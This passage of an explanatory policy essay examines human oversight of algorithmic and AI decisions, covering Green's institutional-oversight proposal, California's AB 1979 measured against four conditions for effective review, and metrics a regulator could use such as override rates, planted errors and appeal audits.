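Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Without that evidence, it may not use the algorithm. Second, the agency must publish its justification, and may not start using the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and it has been approved. Green would not ban algorithms in government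 or remove the people who check them.

If Arkansas had been required to test its care formula and publish the results before using it, disabled people and their doctors might have found the mistake about cerebral palsy before anyone lost hours of care.

One drawback of the proposal is that good evidence about oversight takes years to collect, as the Dane County trial shows, and people would keep suffering from inconsistent human decisions in the meantime. Public approval doesn't guarantee fairness, since a majority may accept a formula that cuts care for a minority. Green also wrote about governments, so the proposal would not cover an insurer or a private hospital unless its regulator imposed a similar test. Still, an agency that has to prove its reviewers can catch errors will probably think harder about their workload than one that only has to employ them.

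### Four conditions, applied to AB 1979

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that an oversight requirement achieves little unless the institution specifies who reviews a decision, when, with what information and with what power to reverse it. A 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, summarised by Duke Health, similarly says that reviewers need knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene. It recommends that hospitals provide for these from the purchase of a system until its retirement, instead of relying on each clinician to be vigilant. Of these four conditions, California's new law does best on authority and worst on time.

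*Knowledge.* AB 1979 doesn't require hospitals to teach doctors about the software. SB 503, a companion law that Newsom signed with it, partly fills the gap. Developers must give hospitals and other users a statement of the system's intended uses and foreseeable risks, along with documentation of its training data and performance. But a hospital could leave this information with its purchasing department and not pass it on to doctors.

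AB 1979 does not mention time in either the duty or the definitions. A hospital that gives a radiologist twice as many scans because AI now helps her has arguably taken away her ability to judge them independently, but she would have to persuade someone that "reasonable steps" include a lighter workload.

*Authority.* The phrase "independent professional judgment" is the strongest part of the law, since a hospital that ordered its doctors to follow the software would plainly violate it. Subtler pressure is harder to stop. Another bill, AB 2575, would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for relying on such software or for declining to. It would also have kept developers from escaping liability by arguing that the clinician should have overridden the output. Newsom vetoed it, according to Holland & Knight, because its "solely based on" standard of evidence was impractical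 and the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge such disputes.

A doctor can presumably reject a recommendation for her own patient. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* calls for a broader ability to intervene, including the power to suspend or reverse the consequences of a decision. AB 1979 does not give any clinician the power to switch off a tool that is failing across a whole ward, or require the hospital to have a safe way of working without it.

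### What a regulator could measure

A regulator could check each of these conditions with numbers, most of which hospitals and insurers already have or could easily collect.

Override rates are the easiest measure to obtain and the easiest to misread. A low rate may mean that reviewers are inattentive or that the system is good. It becomes more useful once an independent audit has estimated how often the system is wrong. If reviewers override a share *r* of outputs and a share *e* are wrong, the reviewers have caught at most *r*/*e* of the errors, even if every override was correct. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers override 2%, they are missing at least four errors in every five. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are catching most of the errors, as the judges in Angelova's study showed.

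Time per case can reveal that a review was nominal, but it can't prove that a review was real, because someone may leave a file open without reading it. It works best as a warning sign. If the median denial takes less time than opening the patient's record, a regulator can conclude without further investigation that nobody read it. The regulator could also compare the number of decisions with reviewers' paid hours, which are harder to fake than timestamps. Setting a legal minimum time per case would be riskier, since staff might treat it as the expected time for every case, including the difficult ones.

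Planted errors give the most direct evidence. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing how clinicians respond to incorrect AI advice, which would reveal commission errors, and to deliberately withheld recommendations, which would reveal omission errors. The test must also include correct advice, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. To protect patients, the hospital should use old cases or make sure it can withdraw a planted error before anyone acts on it.

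The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If one doctor catches 15 out of 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. If a department catches 150 out of 200, the range narrows to about 68% to 81%. The results are therefore more useful for judging an institution's arrangements than for ranking its staff. The errors should also be rare and spread over ordinary working days, because a reviewer who expects a test will read more carefully.

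Appeal results show whether a second review changes the outcome, but only for people who appeal, so the regulator would also need to audit a random sample of denials that were not appealed. The auditors would have to see what the first reviewer saw. Knight reports that most insurers can show that somebody looked at a case, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation that were on the screen at the time. Without that record, an auditor can find out that a denial was wrong, but not whether the person who signed it could have noticed the error.
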